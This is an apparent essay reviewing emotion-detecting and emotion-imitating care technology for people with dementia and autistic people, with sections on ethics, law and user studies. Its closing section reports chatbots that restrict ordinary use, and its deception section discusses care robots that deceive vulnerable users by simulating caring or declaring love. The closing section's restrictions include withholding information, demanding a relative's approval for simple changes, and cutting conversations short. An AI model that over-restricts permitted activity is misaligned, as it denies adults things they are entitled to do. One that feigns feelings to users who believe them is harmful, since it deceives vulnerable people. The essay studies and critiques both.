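Only three of the seven systems contact a caregiver. The home cameras learn the user's normal daily routine and contact a caregiver when they detect something unexpected. The other four systems leave the user with only the machine's response, which is probably harmless when that response is a change of lighting but is little use to someone with a broken wrist.

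Hartmann and colleagues left out systems that only detect whether someone is stressed, so their survey isn't a good guide to devices designed to detect one specific thing, some of which are much further developed.

### A robot that answers agitation with conversation

Nyamathi and colleagues, based mainly at the University of California, Irvine, are developing a robot for people with moderate to severe dementia that communicates through speech and a screen. They illustrate its use with a fictional resident, Paul, who is 82 and wakes most mornings having forgotten how to use his walker. In their story, an ordinary robot keeps asking Paul, who is angry, how it can help until he shouts at it and almost falls. The new robot detects the change in his face, movements and speech as he starts to get up. It suggests breakfast in a soft voice, shows him a picture of the walker and mentions a former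 colleague from Boeing. It also alerts a caregiver, who moves the walker closer while Paul and the robot talk.

The plan relies on sensors that residents don't have to wear. Cameras and microphones in bedrooms and the living room record faces, movements and speech. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, helps track how people walk. Software estimates heart rate from video of the skin. One model looks for behaviours on a standard agitation checklist, such as kicking, grabbing and screaming. Another sorts feelings into sadness, fear, joy, love, surprise and anger.

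The work has four stages. The team first records residents and collects their life stories from relatives and staff. It then trains models to forecast each person's emotions, agitation and walking. In the third stage, it connects a language model to the life stories and adjusts it to sound more empathetic. The team then tests the robot with recordings of residents on a large screen, followed by student volunteers, some of whom the researchers have deliberately upset. Finally, six residents spend three months each with a robot. During the first month, they get used to it and the team checks whether the robot itself agitates them.

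In the final stage, the robot waits in a corner until the models forecast trouble, then approaches and starts telling a personal story. What it says depends on whether the resident seems afraid or angry. If this fails, staff step in with their usual methods, including medication already prescribed for that resident. Nyamathi and colleagues say they can tolerate some errors in identifying emotions as long as behaviour improves. But confusing fear with anger could matter a good deal, since the robot responds to them differently.

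A more serious weakness of the evaluation is that the team intends to measure residents' agitation and emotions with the models it developed for the robot. If those models misclassify exhausted silence as calm, the robot will offer no help and the evaluation will count the silence as a good result. Interviews with caregivers should catch some of these errors, but probably not those that happen when no caregiver is in the room.

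By mid-2024 the team had software that recognised 16 actions with 99% accuracy on its test data, but the data came from public sources and staged recordings. The first emotion model was trained on healthy people, using actors in a laboratory and scenes from the television series *Friends*. To adapt it, the team labelled recordings of 78 people with dementia. Role-plays also showed that loud televisions drown out the conversations the software has to pick up.

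Residents were originally due to meet the robot in month 16 of a two-year project, but in October 2026 the team was still publishing design work. In *Evaluation of Personas and Daily Activity Maps to Inform Clinical Care*, Nyamathi, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) asked 15 caregivers, clinicians and designers to judge profiles of fictional residents that will help train the robot's conversation. Nobody with dementia took part, and no results from residents using the robot seem to have appeared.

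Some evidence supports separate parts of the idea. In *A Novel Multimodal System to Predict Agitation in People with Dementia*, Badawi, Elmoghazy and colleagues (2024) combined a wristband with video that masks people's features. They found patterns in the wristband data at least six minutes before agitation in people with severe dementia. Six minutes is long enough for a nurse to finish with one resident and walk to another, although the study was a proof of concept.

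*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled six studies with 650 participants and found that robots reduced neuropsychiatric symptoms such as agitation and anxiety by 0.44 standard deviations. The expected effect in a new setting ranged from a worsening of 0.42 to an improvement of 1.30, so a care home could see no benefit or some harm. The largest improvement came from a robot pet, which suggests that a robot may not need to forecast anything to be comforting.

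### Automated pain assessment

Researchers have a more developed method for pain. The Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index takes scores from the Facial Action Coding System and adds up only those for movements that consistently accompany pain:

pain score = brow lowering + max(cheek raising, eyelid tightening) + max(nose wrinkling, upper-lip raising) + eye closure

Eye closure scores 0 or 1, and every other movement scores from 0 to 5. Only the higher score counts between cheek raising and eyelid tightening, and between nose wrinkling and lip raising, so the highest possible total is 16. If a woman's brow lowering is 3, her cheek raising 2, her eyelid tightening 4, her nose wrinkling 1 and her lip raising 2, and her eyes are closed, her total is 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 10. Scoring faces this way is slow and requires extensive training, so it is an obvious job for software.

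Taati and colleagues, who include Alex Mihailidis from the COACH project, describe the leading pain-detection model for older adults. It compares each image with a neutral picture of the same person, so that it is less likely to classify permanent wrinkles or a lopsided face as pain. Its training data included videos of 95 older people, 48 of whom had severe dementia and lived in care homes. Researchers are now evaluating it in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan. Using a neutral picture is sensible, but it can't help much if someone's face barely moves when they are in pain.

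Recordings of older people in pain are scarce, partly because of privacy rules. Taati and colleagues therefore generated 10,710 artificial images of faces with and without pain. They used the images to check existing models for bias, and found that adding the older faces to the training data improved a model's average precision on real clinical recordings by 2.4 percentage points.

Care homes already use PainChek, a phone and tablet app in which software does only part of the pain assessment. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (2025) describes how it works. The app scans the person's face for three seconds and looks for nine signs of pain. A caregiver then checks for 33 other signs in the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each sign found adds one point. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15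 moderate pain and 16 or more severe pain.

The face can therefore contribute at most nine points, which alone would indicate no more than mild pain. Someone whose face doesn't move at all could still reach the severe category through the caregiver's answers. This protects people whose expressions are hard to read, but it also makes the result depend heavily on a human observer.

*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) tested the PainChek app with 103 US nursing-home residents who had moderate to severe cognitive impairment. One rater used PainChek and another used the Abbey Pain Scale, an older observation scale, without knowing each other's results. They agreed in 92.7% of cases for no pain, 69.1% for mild pain, 75% for moderate pain and 83.3% for severe pain. Two members of the research team work for PainChek. The larger limitation is that both raters relied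 on observation, so they could agree and still miss pain that a resident doesn't show.

*Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* draws on 2,125,022 assessments of 89,230 residents in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, made with the PainChek app between 2018 and 2023. Staff with two hours of training on the app made about 24 assessments per resident, so ordinary care workers can evidently fit it into their routines. These figures don't show whether residents received better treatment afterwards. Staff have to decide to scan someone, so the app is better suited to judging suspected pain than to finding pain that nobody suspects. A camera that watches continuously could find unsuspected pain, but it would intrude much more on privacy.

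### Predicting aggressive episodes in autistic people

Imbiriba and colleagues enrolled 86 autistic patients in four US psychiatric hospitals. Eight couldn't wear the wristband, often because they disliked how it felt, and another eight left hospital before being observed. The remaining 70 were aged 5 to 19. Nearly half spoke few words or none, and 43% had an intellectual disability. Staff watched them for 497 hours during lessons, therapy, meals and free time, and logged 6,665 episodes: 3,983 of self-injury, 2,063 of tantrums or meltdowns and 619 of aggression towards other people. One patient accounted for 1,318 of the self-injury episodes, about a third.

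The wristband recorded pulse, skin conductance and movement. Every 15 seconds, a model used the last one to three minutes of data to estimate the risk of an episode in the next one to three minutes. Imbiriba and colleagues measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen moment with an episode ahead than to one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For the three-minute forecast, the model they considered most reliable scored 0.80. On patients whose data the models had never used, scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.82 depending on the type of model.

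The model predicts an episode at some point within the next three minutes, so a caregiver might have nearly three minutes' warning or only a few seconds. People often misdescribe this result as a full three minutes' warning.

*Using Wearable Technology to Predict the Occurrence of Severe Behavior Problems* (Romani, D'Mello and colleagues, 2026), a review of 13 studies with 188 participants in total, identifies a bigger problem. The best models of Imbiriba and colleagues also used the time since the last aggressive episode, which human observers had recorded. Without that information, the score for new patients dropped from 0.82 to 0.56, barely better than chance. A nurse who has just seen a boy hit himself already knows that he may do it again, so a wristband's warning would add little. Romani and colleagues also found weaknesses in the other predictive studies. For instance, an earlier study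 of 20 patients used data from the same person in both training and testing.

In the newest study, *Predicting behavioral escalation in students with autism using physiological and movement data* (Lamb, Owens and colleagues, 2026), 30 autistic pupils aged 6 to 14 wore a sensor ring during the school day for four weeks. Escalations ranged from fidgeting to aggression, and the best model recognised the period before one with 85.2% accuracy. Lamb, Owens and colleagues report that bodily changes were detectable about two to five minutes ahead.

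This is encouraging because it comes from ordinary classrooms and doesn't seem to rely on a record of recent outbursts. But the data consisted of 30-second stretches, each overlapping the next by half, and the researchers divided these at random between training and testing. A test stretch could therefore share 15 seconds with one used in training, and Romani and colleagues warn that this kind of overlap inflates results. Lamb and colleagues also tested the model on pupils left out of training, and describe its performance on them as reasonable. They analysed all the data afterwards, so no teacher received an alert, and nobody yet knows whether alerts would prevent an outburst or how many false alarms teachers would tolerate.

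### Why a narrow target is easier to defend

Despite these problems, trying to detect pain or an imminent outburst is easier to justify than trying to name whatever the user is feeling, partly because other people can check the result. When two observers independently coded a sample of the hospital episodes, their agreement ranged from 0.86 to 0.95 depending on the type of behaviour, where 1 is perfect. Researchers can test a prediction of self-injury against what happens next. Pain is harder to check, but validated scales exist, and a caregiver can press gently on a sore shoulder or see whether a painkiller helps. There is no obvious similar check for whether a silent man is sad or just thoughtful.

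A narrow finding also makes it clearer what to do. Possible pain calls for an examination, and if the device was wrong, the main loss is usually a few minutes of a nurse's time. "Sadness" might call for company, solitude or nothing at all. Grief can also be a fitting response to a loss, whereas almost everyone with a toothache wants it treated.

Even a system designed to detect only pain relies on signals that can have other causes. Raised cheeks add to the pain score, but they are also part of a happy smile. *Pain in Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2026 review, notes that the restlessness, cries and withdrawal recorded on observation scales can indicate pain but are also common symptoms of the disease. A high score is therefore a good reason to examine someone before deciding whether to medicate them.

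Narrow targets can also miss quiet suffering. Wearables that predict aggression look for dangerous or disruptive behaviour, and the robot's checklist consists largely of things that make work for staff. Neither would pick up a terrified resident who sits motionless. Pain assessment comes closer to the original concern about people whose distress nobody notices, because its target is the person's suffering.

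### Calming someone who has a reason to complain

People often become agitated for good reasons. They may be hungry, in pain, bored, or angry that somebody has made a decision for them. A psychiatrist in the 2026 study by Nyamathi and colleagues gave the example of a caregiver who tries to talk a resident out of wearing a heavy jacket on a hot day. The resident gets upset because he wants to choose his own clothes. A robot that distracts him with stories about his old job might calm him, but he still wouldn't have his jacket. Hartmann and colleagues similarly object that negative emotions can be legitimate.

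Defenders of detection can reply that an alert brings someone who can look for the cause. In Paul's story, the conversation keeps him safe for a minute or two, but the caregiver with the walker helps him get up, which is what he wanted. Behaviour analysts similarly work out what an autistic child gains from an outburst, such as attention or a break from a hard task. Romani and colleagues suggest that a caregiver who receives a warning could then prompt the child to ask for attention, or simply give it, before the child hits anyone to get it.

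I'm going to home is a harder case.

A resident who says he wants to go home and heads for the door usually can't have what he asks for. In a study by Nyamathi and colleagues, a psychiatrist advised telling him he is safe, not arguing about whether this is his home, and drawing his attention to something else. A nurse scientist in the study would first listen and repeat back what he has said. Listening first seems better, since he may want to go home because he is lonely, needs the toilet or has a pain he can't describe. The paper also cites research in which learning residents' life stories helped staff to see difficult behaviour as a sign of unmet needs.

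The reply holds only if a person is alerted and has time to come. Four of the seven responding systems in Hartmann and colleagues' survey don't contact a caregiver. When a system does, its alerts go to overstretched staff, whose exhaustion was one of the reasons for building it. Lamb and colleagues recommend setting a separate threshold for each pupil and holding back repeated alerts. This would reduce the burden on staff, but holding back repeated alerts could hide the fact that a pupil is still complaining.

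Soothing a resident can also make the cause of the distress harder to find. By the time a nurse arrives, a resident with a sore hip may be chatting happily about aeroplanes, and an evaluation that counts only agitation would record a success. Designers could reduce this risk by having the robot alert staff before it starts talking and report what the resident was doing and what had just happened. Researchers could then count how often staff found and dealt with a cause, as well as how often the resident became quiet.

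## The case against reading or imitating emotion

Some critics want designers to build assistants that neither read nor imitate emotion. Such a device would guide a user through the steps of handwashing, saying "Please pick up the soap" in the same even voice every morning. It would not estimate whether she was sad or tell her that it had missed her. Because it would never try to soothe anyone, it could not distract a resident from mentioning his sore hip by doing so. Supporters believe this design avoids the wrongs of prying into what people feel and pretending to feel something in return.

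### Four objections to reading emotion

Hartmann and colleagues argue against using assistants to pry into people's emotions. They first object that developers reduce emotions to what a sensor can detect. A pulse or a frown is part of an emotion, but it doesn't show what the emotion is about. Following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, they hold that people learn through their emotions what matters in their own idea of a good life. A man who is upset that he now needs help with his buttons has understood something true about his situation, and the label "unpleasant, highly activated" doesn't capture it. This objection overlaps with scientific doubts about reading faces, but it would still apply to software that labelled every feeling correctly.

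Their second objection is to "solutionism", the habit of applying technical fixes to social or political problems. Someone who sees a carer for twenty minutes a day may be sad because twenty minutes isn't enough. If a developer defines the problem as negative emotion, a colour-changing lamp starts to look like a remedy, and better social services get overlooked. A defender could reply that a care home can both buy sensors and hire nurses.

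Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, doubted that this would happen. Staff made up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, and they expected many managers to use any labour-saving machine to cut staff. They also pointed out that the people who wash residents or clean their rooms are often the only people residents regularly talk to, so a robot that takes over the cleaning may also take away that conversation. This was a prediction, though the pressure on budgets was real.

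The third objection concerns emotional privacy, the right to decide who knows what you feel and how much they know. People use this right when they tell a nurse they're fine. Sensors in a home can run all day and night, and the user may need the system to keep living there, so she can't refuse it as easily as she could refuse a smartwatch. If it notifies her carers whenever she seems sad, she may learn to hide her sadness. Hartmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that suppressing negative emotions can harm health and that accepting them may improve it. A system meant to improve her wellbeing could therefore damage it. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that operators can replace a mild response with a more invasive one at any time. For example, a system that dims a lamp could later start sending messages to her daughter.

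Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that current systems understand emotion well enough to interfere much with anyone's inner life, which is in some tension with the privacy objection. But a wrong reading can intrude too. If a message wrongly tells a daughter that her mother was "sad" at four o'clock, the daughter will probably ask about it, and a mother who can't remember the afternoon will have trouble disputing it. A more accurate system would avoid that mistake but expose more of what the mother really feels. This is why I consider privacy the strongest of the four objections.

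Their fourth objection is that machine learning pushes unusual reactions towards a norm. Developers often discard data far from the average and label unclear cases by majority vote. People whose illness or disability has changed their expressions are probably overrepresented among the discarded cases. Training data also come from the past, so the software may treat any change as a symptom. If a woman discovers a late-night radio play and starts going to bed at one, home cameras that alert caregivers to unexpected behaviour might report her new hobby as a problem. Fitting the software to each individual stops it from pushing reactions towards a norm, but makes it more likely to treat change as a symptom.

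Richer theories of emotion, such as the affect control theory behind Hoey's work, might answer the first objection. Hartmann and colleagues leave that question open but think most of their concerns would remain. Even so, they do not call for a ban but want research on whether people with dementia could benefit, which they call central to any justification.

### The argument from deception

An assistant could respect emotional privacy completely and still tell every user that it loves them. Sparrow and Sparrow object to this kind of pretence. Their argument has four premises:

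1. Robots do not care about anyone and can at most simulate caring.
2. When people feel cared for by a robot, and are happier for it, this is nearly always because they mistakenly believe that it cares.
3. People want to be cared for, and not merely to believe that they are, so the illusion doesn't give them what they want.
4. Intentionally deceiving people, even to make them happy, treats them as objects to manipulate.

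They conclude that it is wrong to put robots in caring roles where they could succeed only by deceiving people.

They support the first premise by arguing that care depends on shared frailty. A friend may cry with you because she too can lose people, but a machine that can't suffer or die can't respond in that way. They accept that there would be nothing wrong with robot friends that really had feelings. For the third premise, they borrow Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that simulates a much better life. Most people would refuse to enter it permanently, which suggests that people want more than pleasant experiences.

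An earlier version of the argument relied more on the user's own duties. Sparrow claimed in *The march of the robot dogs* that doting on a robot pet violates a weak duty to ourselves to see the world accurately. That is a harsh demand to make of someone with Alzheimer's disease. The 2006 paper keeps the duty but treats violating it as a minor fault, and puts more weight on the harm to the user and the supplier's intentions.

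The second premise is the easiest to attack, since people may enjoy a robot without any false beliefs about it. Sparrow and Sparrow reply in a footnote that this pleasure is like an interesting view from the window, which is nice to have but is unlikely to improve anyone's wellbeing much or for long, and can't replace human contact. They give no evidence that the pleasure fades, and a good view can please someone for years. They also count unconscious reactions among the mistaken beliefs. By that standard, a woman who knows the robot is a machine but relaxes when it speaks softly would be deluded. So would anyone who cries at a film, yet few people think film-makers wrong their audiences.

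The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper make a similar reply about Paro, a furry robot seal used in dementia care. They say that Paro can comfort people without anyone intending them to believe it is a real seal, and that deception requires such an intention. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, disagree because they think deception depends on what the user ends up believing. Their best example is doll therapy, in which care staff give ordinary toy dolls to people with dementia. The toymakers never meant to fool an adult, yet many residents come to believe the doll is a living baby. Some try to feed it or give up their own bed so it can sleep.

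This example shows that the enjoyment reply doesn't apply to every user. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that an audience can enjoy a robot as it would a magic show, knowing that there is a trick. They think this is less likely for older people with cognitive limitations, who are among the main intended users of these devices. They consider deception wrong only when it does harm, for instance if a user neglects her friends for the robot, or if her family visits less because she seems to have company. This test is more useful than the one in the original argument, because researchers can count visits.

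van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, tried to find out whether displays of emotion have such effects. Residents of two retirement villages had eight sessions with a humanoid robot over four weeks. It behaved emotively in some sessions and unemotively in others, while a small control group met only the unemotive version. The display of emotion did not seem to affect how well people accepted the robot, how they saw the interaction or how attached they became.

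The emotional displays did no measurable harm, but they also brought no measurable benefit, which makes any risk of deceiving people harder to justify. The study analysed data from only 14 people and measured deception indirectly, through questionnaires about other things. It also excluded two participants because they scored below 15 out of 30 on a test of cognitive function. That made sense in a study of healthy ageing, but these two were the participants most like the users the critics worry about.

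The deception argument seems strong against an assistant that says "I was worried about you" to someone who will believe it, but much weaker against a kind tone of voice, which is not a claim about the machine's feelings. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) notes that human carers also deceive people with dementia, sometimes by saying that a dead parent will "come tomorrow".

### What people with dementia and their families said

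Sparrow and Sparrow proposed to settle the matter by having a representative group of older people question roboticists and critics at length and then vote. The options would have to include realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from a human carer, because almost anyone would prefer a robot to nothing. They expected the group to reject most of the proposed uses.

In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, Löbe and Petersen (2025) interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 family caregivers in Germany, using short comic strips to explain three imagined devices. These were a GPS bracelet, a device that helps with dressing, and a camera system that watches for early signs of negative emotions such as aggression. The camera system alerts the caregiver and suggests to both people what to do, but transmits no pictures or sound.

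Most interviewees disliked the camera system. A man with dementia whom the researchers call Mr Schwarz said he would "rather go somewhere else" if a camera followed him. The assurance that the system would not transmit any images evidently did not reassure him, so better data security alone would not have met his objection. Several people expected constant monitoring to damage trust between the person with dementia and the caregiver. Some caregivers realised that the camera would monitor them too.

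Interviewees also feared that caregivers would use the system to control emotions. Ms Schneider, a caregiver, imagined someone rushing over to calm her at the first sign of anger and compared this to being put on drugs. "Aggression is just part of life, too," she said. Many interviewees thought people with dementia have a right to express their feelings as long as they endanger nobody. They also worried that technology would replace human company.

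Others saw benefits. Ms Lehmann, whose husband has dementia, said that an aggressive argument lasts ten minutes but affects her for much longer. She saw no reason to go through that if a device could warn her and perhaps suggest what to do. Other hopes included a better mood for the person with dementia and less violence against caregivers.

The interviewees viewed the GPS bracelet positively overall despite worrying about privacy, so they were not simply suspicious of technology. But nobody had used the camera system, and all but two of the people with dementia were at an early stage. They could still say when they were angry or afraid. The case for detecting distress is mainly about people who can't, and this study provides very little evidence of what those people would want.

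### How far the law agrees

EU lawmakers have accepted part of the critics' case. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, restricts reading emotion far more than imitating it. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, the law covers AI systems that identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include a face or voice. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, and detecting a smile isn't covered unless the software uses it to infer that the person is happy.

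The definition would therefore cover Paul's companion robot but not an app that looks only for pain. It also would not cover a chatbot that guesses from typed messages that its user is lonely, because the chatbot uses no biometric data. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists inferring emotions from written text as outside the ban on emotion recognition.

That ban applies only at work and in education. Recital 44, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, justifies it by the imbalance of power in those settings and the intrusiveness of the technology. Systems sold strictly for medical or safety reasons are exempt. The sensor ring that Lamb and colleagues tested on autistic pupils might qualify, since it is meant to warn of aggression, but a school that used it to detect boredom would break the law.

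Both justifications apply at least as well to a care home, where residents depend on staff for food and washing. But the ban protects only the staff, because residents are neither employees nor pupils. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* says that those who use such systems need safeguards to keep the systems from detecting workers' emotions. The ban therefore lets a care home use a bedroom camera to infer a resident's anger, but generally not a nurse's.

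Another ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It applies if a system seriously distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It applies even if nobody intended that effect, a position close to Sharkey and Sharkey's view of deception. A robot that used a resident's affection to sell her things she couldn't afford might well break this rule, but one that only told her it loved her probably would not.

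Emotion recognition that escapes the bans still counts as high-risk, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works, test its accuracy and allow for human oversight. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties but left the existing bans and the duty to inform people on schedule:

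| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on emotion recognition at work and in education, and on exploiting disability | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

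The postponement has a lasting effect because older designs can avoid the high-risk duties long after the new date. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private care home could still be installing a 2027 emotion-reading robot in the 2030s.

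Organisations that use emotion recognition already have a duty to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that they need not say what it is for. They must give this notice no later than the first exposure. A resident with dementia may soon forget it, and nothing in the Commission's explanation requires anyone to repeat it. The Act also excludes personal, non-professional use, so a son who installs a system in his mother's flat probably has no duty under this rule to tell her. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out that giving notice doesn't make an otherwise illegal use lawful.

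For AI that imitates emotion, the Act mostly requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A robot can meet that requirement and still tell a user that it enjoyed their company. Laws on companion chatbots deal more directly with the relationships users form with AI.

IEEE 7014-2024, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers both the reading and the imitation of emotion that critics object to. It applies to "emulated empathy", meaning technology that identifies, measures, responds to or simulates emotional states. Designers who follow it build ethical considerations into the whole process of creating and using such technology. The standard is thus based on the assumption that designers can make this technology acceptably, which the strictest critics deny.

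### What the position costs

An assistant that ignores emotion can't tell when it is upsetting someone. COACH could not detect annoyance, even from the woman who told it to shut up. Such an assistant also could not give Ms Lehmann her warning.

Designers can reduce this drawback without inferring anyone's feelings. An assistant could call a carer after two unanswered prompts, or whenever the user presses a large button or says "I'm scared". These measures would help many people, and they respect emotional privacy because the user decides what to reveal. But they only work if the user asks for help or stops cooperating. Suppose a woman with dementia mistakes her reflection for an intruder. She is too frightened to speak, and she obeys every prompt because she fears what will happen if she doesn't. The assistant records five completed steps and doesn't call her carer.

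## The case for leaving the choice to the user

An assistant that detected fear could have helped the woman who took her reflection for an intruder. But Mr Schwarz, the man with dementia who said he would go somewhere else if a camera followed him, would not want one. Disability-rights advocates care mainly about who decides how the assistant behaves, not about finding one design to suit both people. They think the person who has to live with it should normally decide, with as much help as she needs. A retired manager, for example, could choose a deferential voice, a pain alarm, both or neither.

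### Dignity of risk

Dignity of risk goes back to *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972), whose title uses the standard term of the time. Perske ran an association for children with intellectual disabilities in Omaha and had toured services in Sweden and Denmark. In Stockholm, youth clubs expected members to find their own way to a clubroom in the middle of the city. Leaders sometimes took a group to an unfamiliar district and left them to get home by asking strangers and working out the buses. In the Örebro district, a 19-year-old with Down's syndrome operated a punch press that could have crushed his hand.

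Perske gave two main reasons for allowing this. People who never face ordinary risks don't learn to handle them, and constant protection damages their dignity, both in their own eyes and in other people's. He asked for a "fair and prudent share" of risk, matched to what each person can do, so his argument doesn't justify leaving a confused man alone with a hot stove. His evidence was what he saw on his visits. He gave no accident figures, and he admitted he was guessing when he suggested that workers stayed safe because their foremen expected them to. *40 Big Ideas*, from the University of Minnesota's Institute on Community Integration, still treats the right to be in risky situations as a foundation of person-centred planning.

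An affect-sensitive assistant usually poses smaller risks than a punch press does. If a woman turns off its distress alerts, she may cry for an hour before anyone comes, but she may also argue furiously with her sister on the phone and make up later that day without her daughter finding out.

### Who has the right to decide

Supported decision-making means helping a person make their own decision instead of deciding for them. Its legal basis is Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which guarantees equal recognition before the law. In *General comment No. 1*, which interprets the article, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2014) distinguishes legal capacity, which means holding rights and being able to act on them in law, from mental capacity, which means a person's decision-making skills. The committee says everyone has legal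 capacity, however weak their skills. It rejects the common government practice of denying legal capacity because a person has a diagnosis, has made a choice with bad consequences, or has failed a test of understanding.

A diagnosis alone doesn't show which choices a person can make. Someone with moderate dementia may be able to choose between a brisk voice and a gentle one, since she can listen to both and point. Whether a company may keep a year of her heart-rate data is a much harder question to understand, and many people without dementia would struggle with it. Ability also changes with the time and the setting. Köhler, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics, design, and implementation criteria of digital assistive technologies*, note that disorientation brings anxiety and confusion, which may affect decisions. A man who is lost in his own corridor at dusk may be unable to make a decision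 that he managed easily after breakfast.

Support can come from a trusted friend, from information in plain language, or from people who learn the person's unusual way of communicating. The person can refuse support or end it at any time. When the choice is about an assistant, support might mean a week's trial, with a friend asking each evening how it went.

More controversially, the committee rejects tests of understanding, arguing that assessors apply them in a discriminatory way and can't reliably judge the inner workings of someone's mind. But without any test, it is hard to see who could stop a man from giving his savings to a company whose chatbot flatters him. The committee would instead protect people against undue influence, whose signs include fear, threats, deception and manipulation, while respecting their right to take risks and make mistakes. If nobody can establish what a person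 wants after a serious effort, others should act on the "best interpretation" of that person's will and preferences rather than their own view of the person's best interests. Governments have been slow to follow. In 2025 the committee was still urging North Korea to abolish guardianship, according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

UK law keeps a test of understanding, but the courts now give more weight to the wishes of people who fail it. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) concerns adults who lack the mental capacity to make decisions about their care and where they live. The court held that they can still give or withhold valid consent to confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings. They need only enough awareness of their living arrangements to know and communicate whether they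 are happy with them. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt.

The ruling is about confinement, so it applies to emotion-reading devices only by analogy. By that analogy, if a resident hates the camera in her room, her objection counts whatever her score on a capacity test, but if she merely puts up with it, she might be treated as agreeing. The barristers Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) explain in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that the court accepts tacit consent from someone who understands her situation and doesn't object despite a realistic opportunity to do so. The charities Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society had argued instead that people can't validly consent to care arrangements that assessors have found them unable to decide about. A finding of consent removes the legal safeguards for a deprivation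 of liberty, including the right to go to court.

### What 45 people with cognitive impairment experienced

Research on chatbots gives some reason to be wary of tacit consent. Of the 45 people in Meng and colleagues' study, all aged 60 or over, 22 had mild impairment, 12 moderate and 11 severe. The interviews lasted up to 55 minutes and covered the chatbots and health apps that people used. Doctors or relatives spoke for everyone with severe impairment and for three people with moderate impairment. From the transcripts the researchers identified five mechanisms through which the software shaped or restricted what people did:

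| Mechanism | Example | Difficulty for a user |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | A man asks whether his dizziness is serious, and the chatbot mentions many possible causes and recommends a doctor | Another man wants only a general idea but keeps getting the same advice |
| Human oversight embedding | An app won't let a man change a reminder time until a relative scans their face | Everything seems to need someone else's approval |
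| Cognitive engagement maintenance | A man has lost his medicine, and the app asks whether he opened a certain drawer yesterday | The questions continue when the user is tired |
| Human–AI relationship regulation | A chatbot discourages long conversations: it "will actually push me away", one man says | A man wants to go on talking because it is easier than talking to people |
| Risk transparency and control | An app gives notice that it is recording | A man doesn't understand the notice and feels uneasy |

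Cognitive engagement maintenance keeps the user thinking. The other four mechanisms reduce risk by limiting the software or by giving somebody else a say.

The man who asked about his dizziness trusted the chatbot more because it didn't claim to have the answer. But he resented having to consult his family about things he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." He wanted caution about a medical question and freedom in ordinary matters, and no single setting for "mild impairment" would give him both. A woman of 66 called the accessibility features themselves "big barriers". She complained of extra steps, compulsory helpers, and limits on chatting time and information, all for tasks she could originally do alone.

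Almost everyone with mild impairment described tensions of this kind. They used the software often, asked it open-ended questions, and could tell when a restriction went further than they needed. People with severe impairment mostly used it for a reminder or the next step in a task, while someone else handled the rest. A face scan that humiliates a man who can set his own alarm is a small burden for a man whose son already presses the buttons, and a doctor who checks the chatbot's advice may catch a dangerous mistake. One man with moderate impairment said that earlier in his illness he would have been angry at getting so little information, but now it was "just right for me".

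Nobody with severe impairment told the researchers anything similar. A relative said of one such woman, "She just does whatever she's told." She may have been content, resigned, or no longer able to work out that the software was restricting her. Meng and colleagues therefore don't count a lack of complaints as success. They point out that a design can look better in caregivers' reports because it has stopped people from taking part. The Supreme Court's condition of a realistic opportunity to object is important for the same reason, because a woman whose family presses every button for her may never get one.

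The evidence that protection helped people with severe impairment comes from doctors and relatives. The doctors mostly saw patients in clinics, while the relatives lived with them, so the two groups could interpret the same behaviour differently. Meng and colleagues removed or qualified proxy statements that went beyond what a caregiver could observe, which makes their account more trustworthy but leaves almost nothing about how the 11 people with severe impairment experienced the protection. The direct interviews also have problems, because people with memory impairments had to recall past use, each gave only one interview, and the interview guide already asked about refusals, required confirmations and risk reminders. The researchers reply that the guide only organised the conversations and that they built their categories from the transcripts.

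More importantly, the study didn't measure outcomes, so it can't show how many harmful decisions the family checks prevented, if any. Users' feelings about a check don't show whether it worked, since one that a user hated may have saved him from a double dose of medicine. The study also looked at control over chatbots and health apps in general and didn't test emotion recognition separately.

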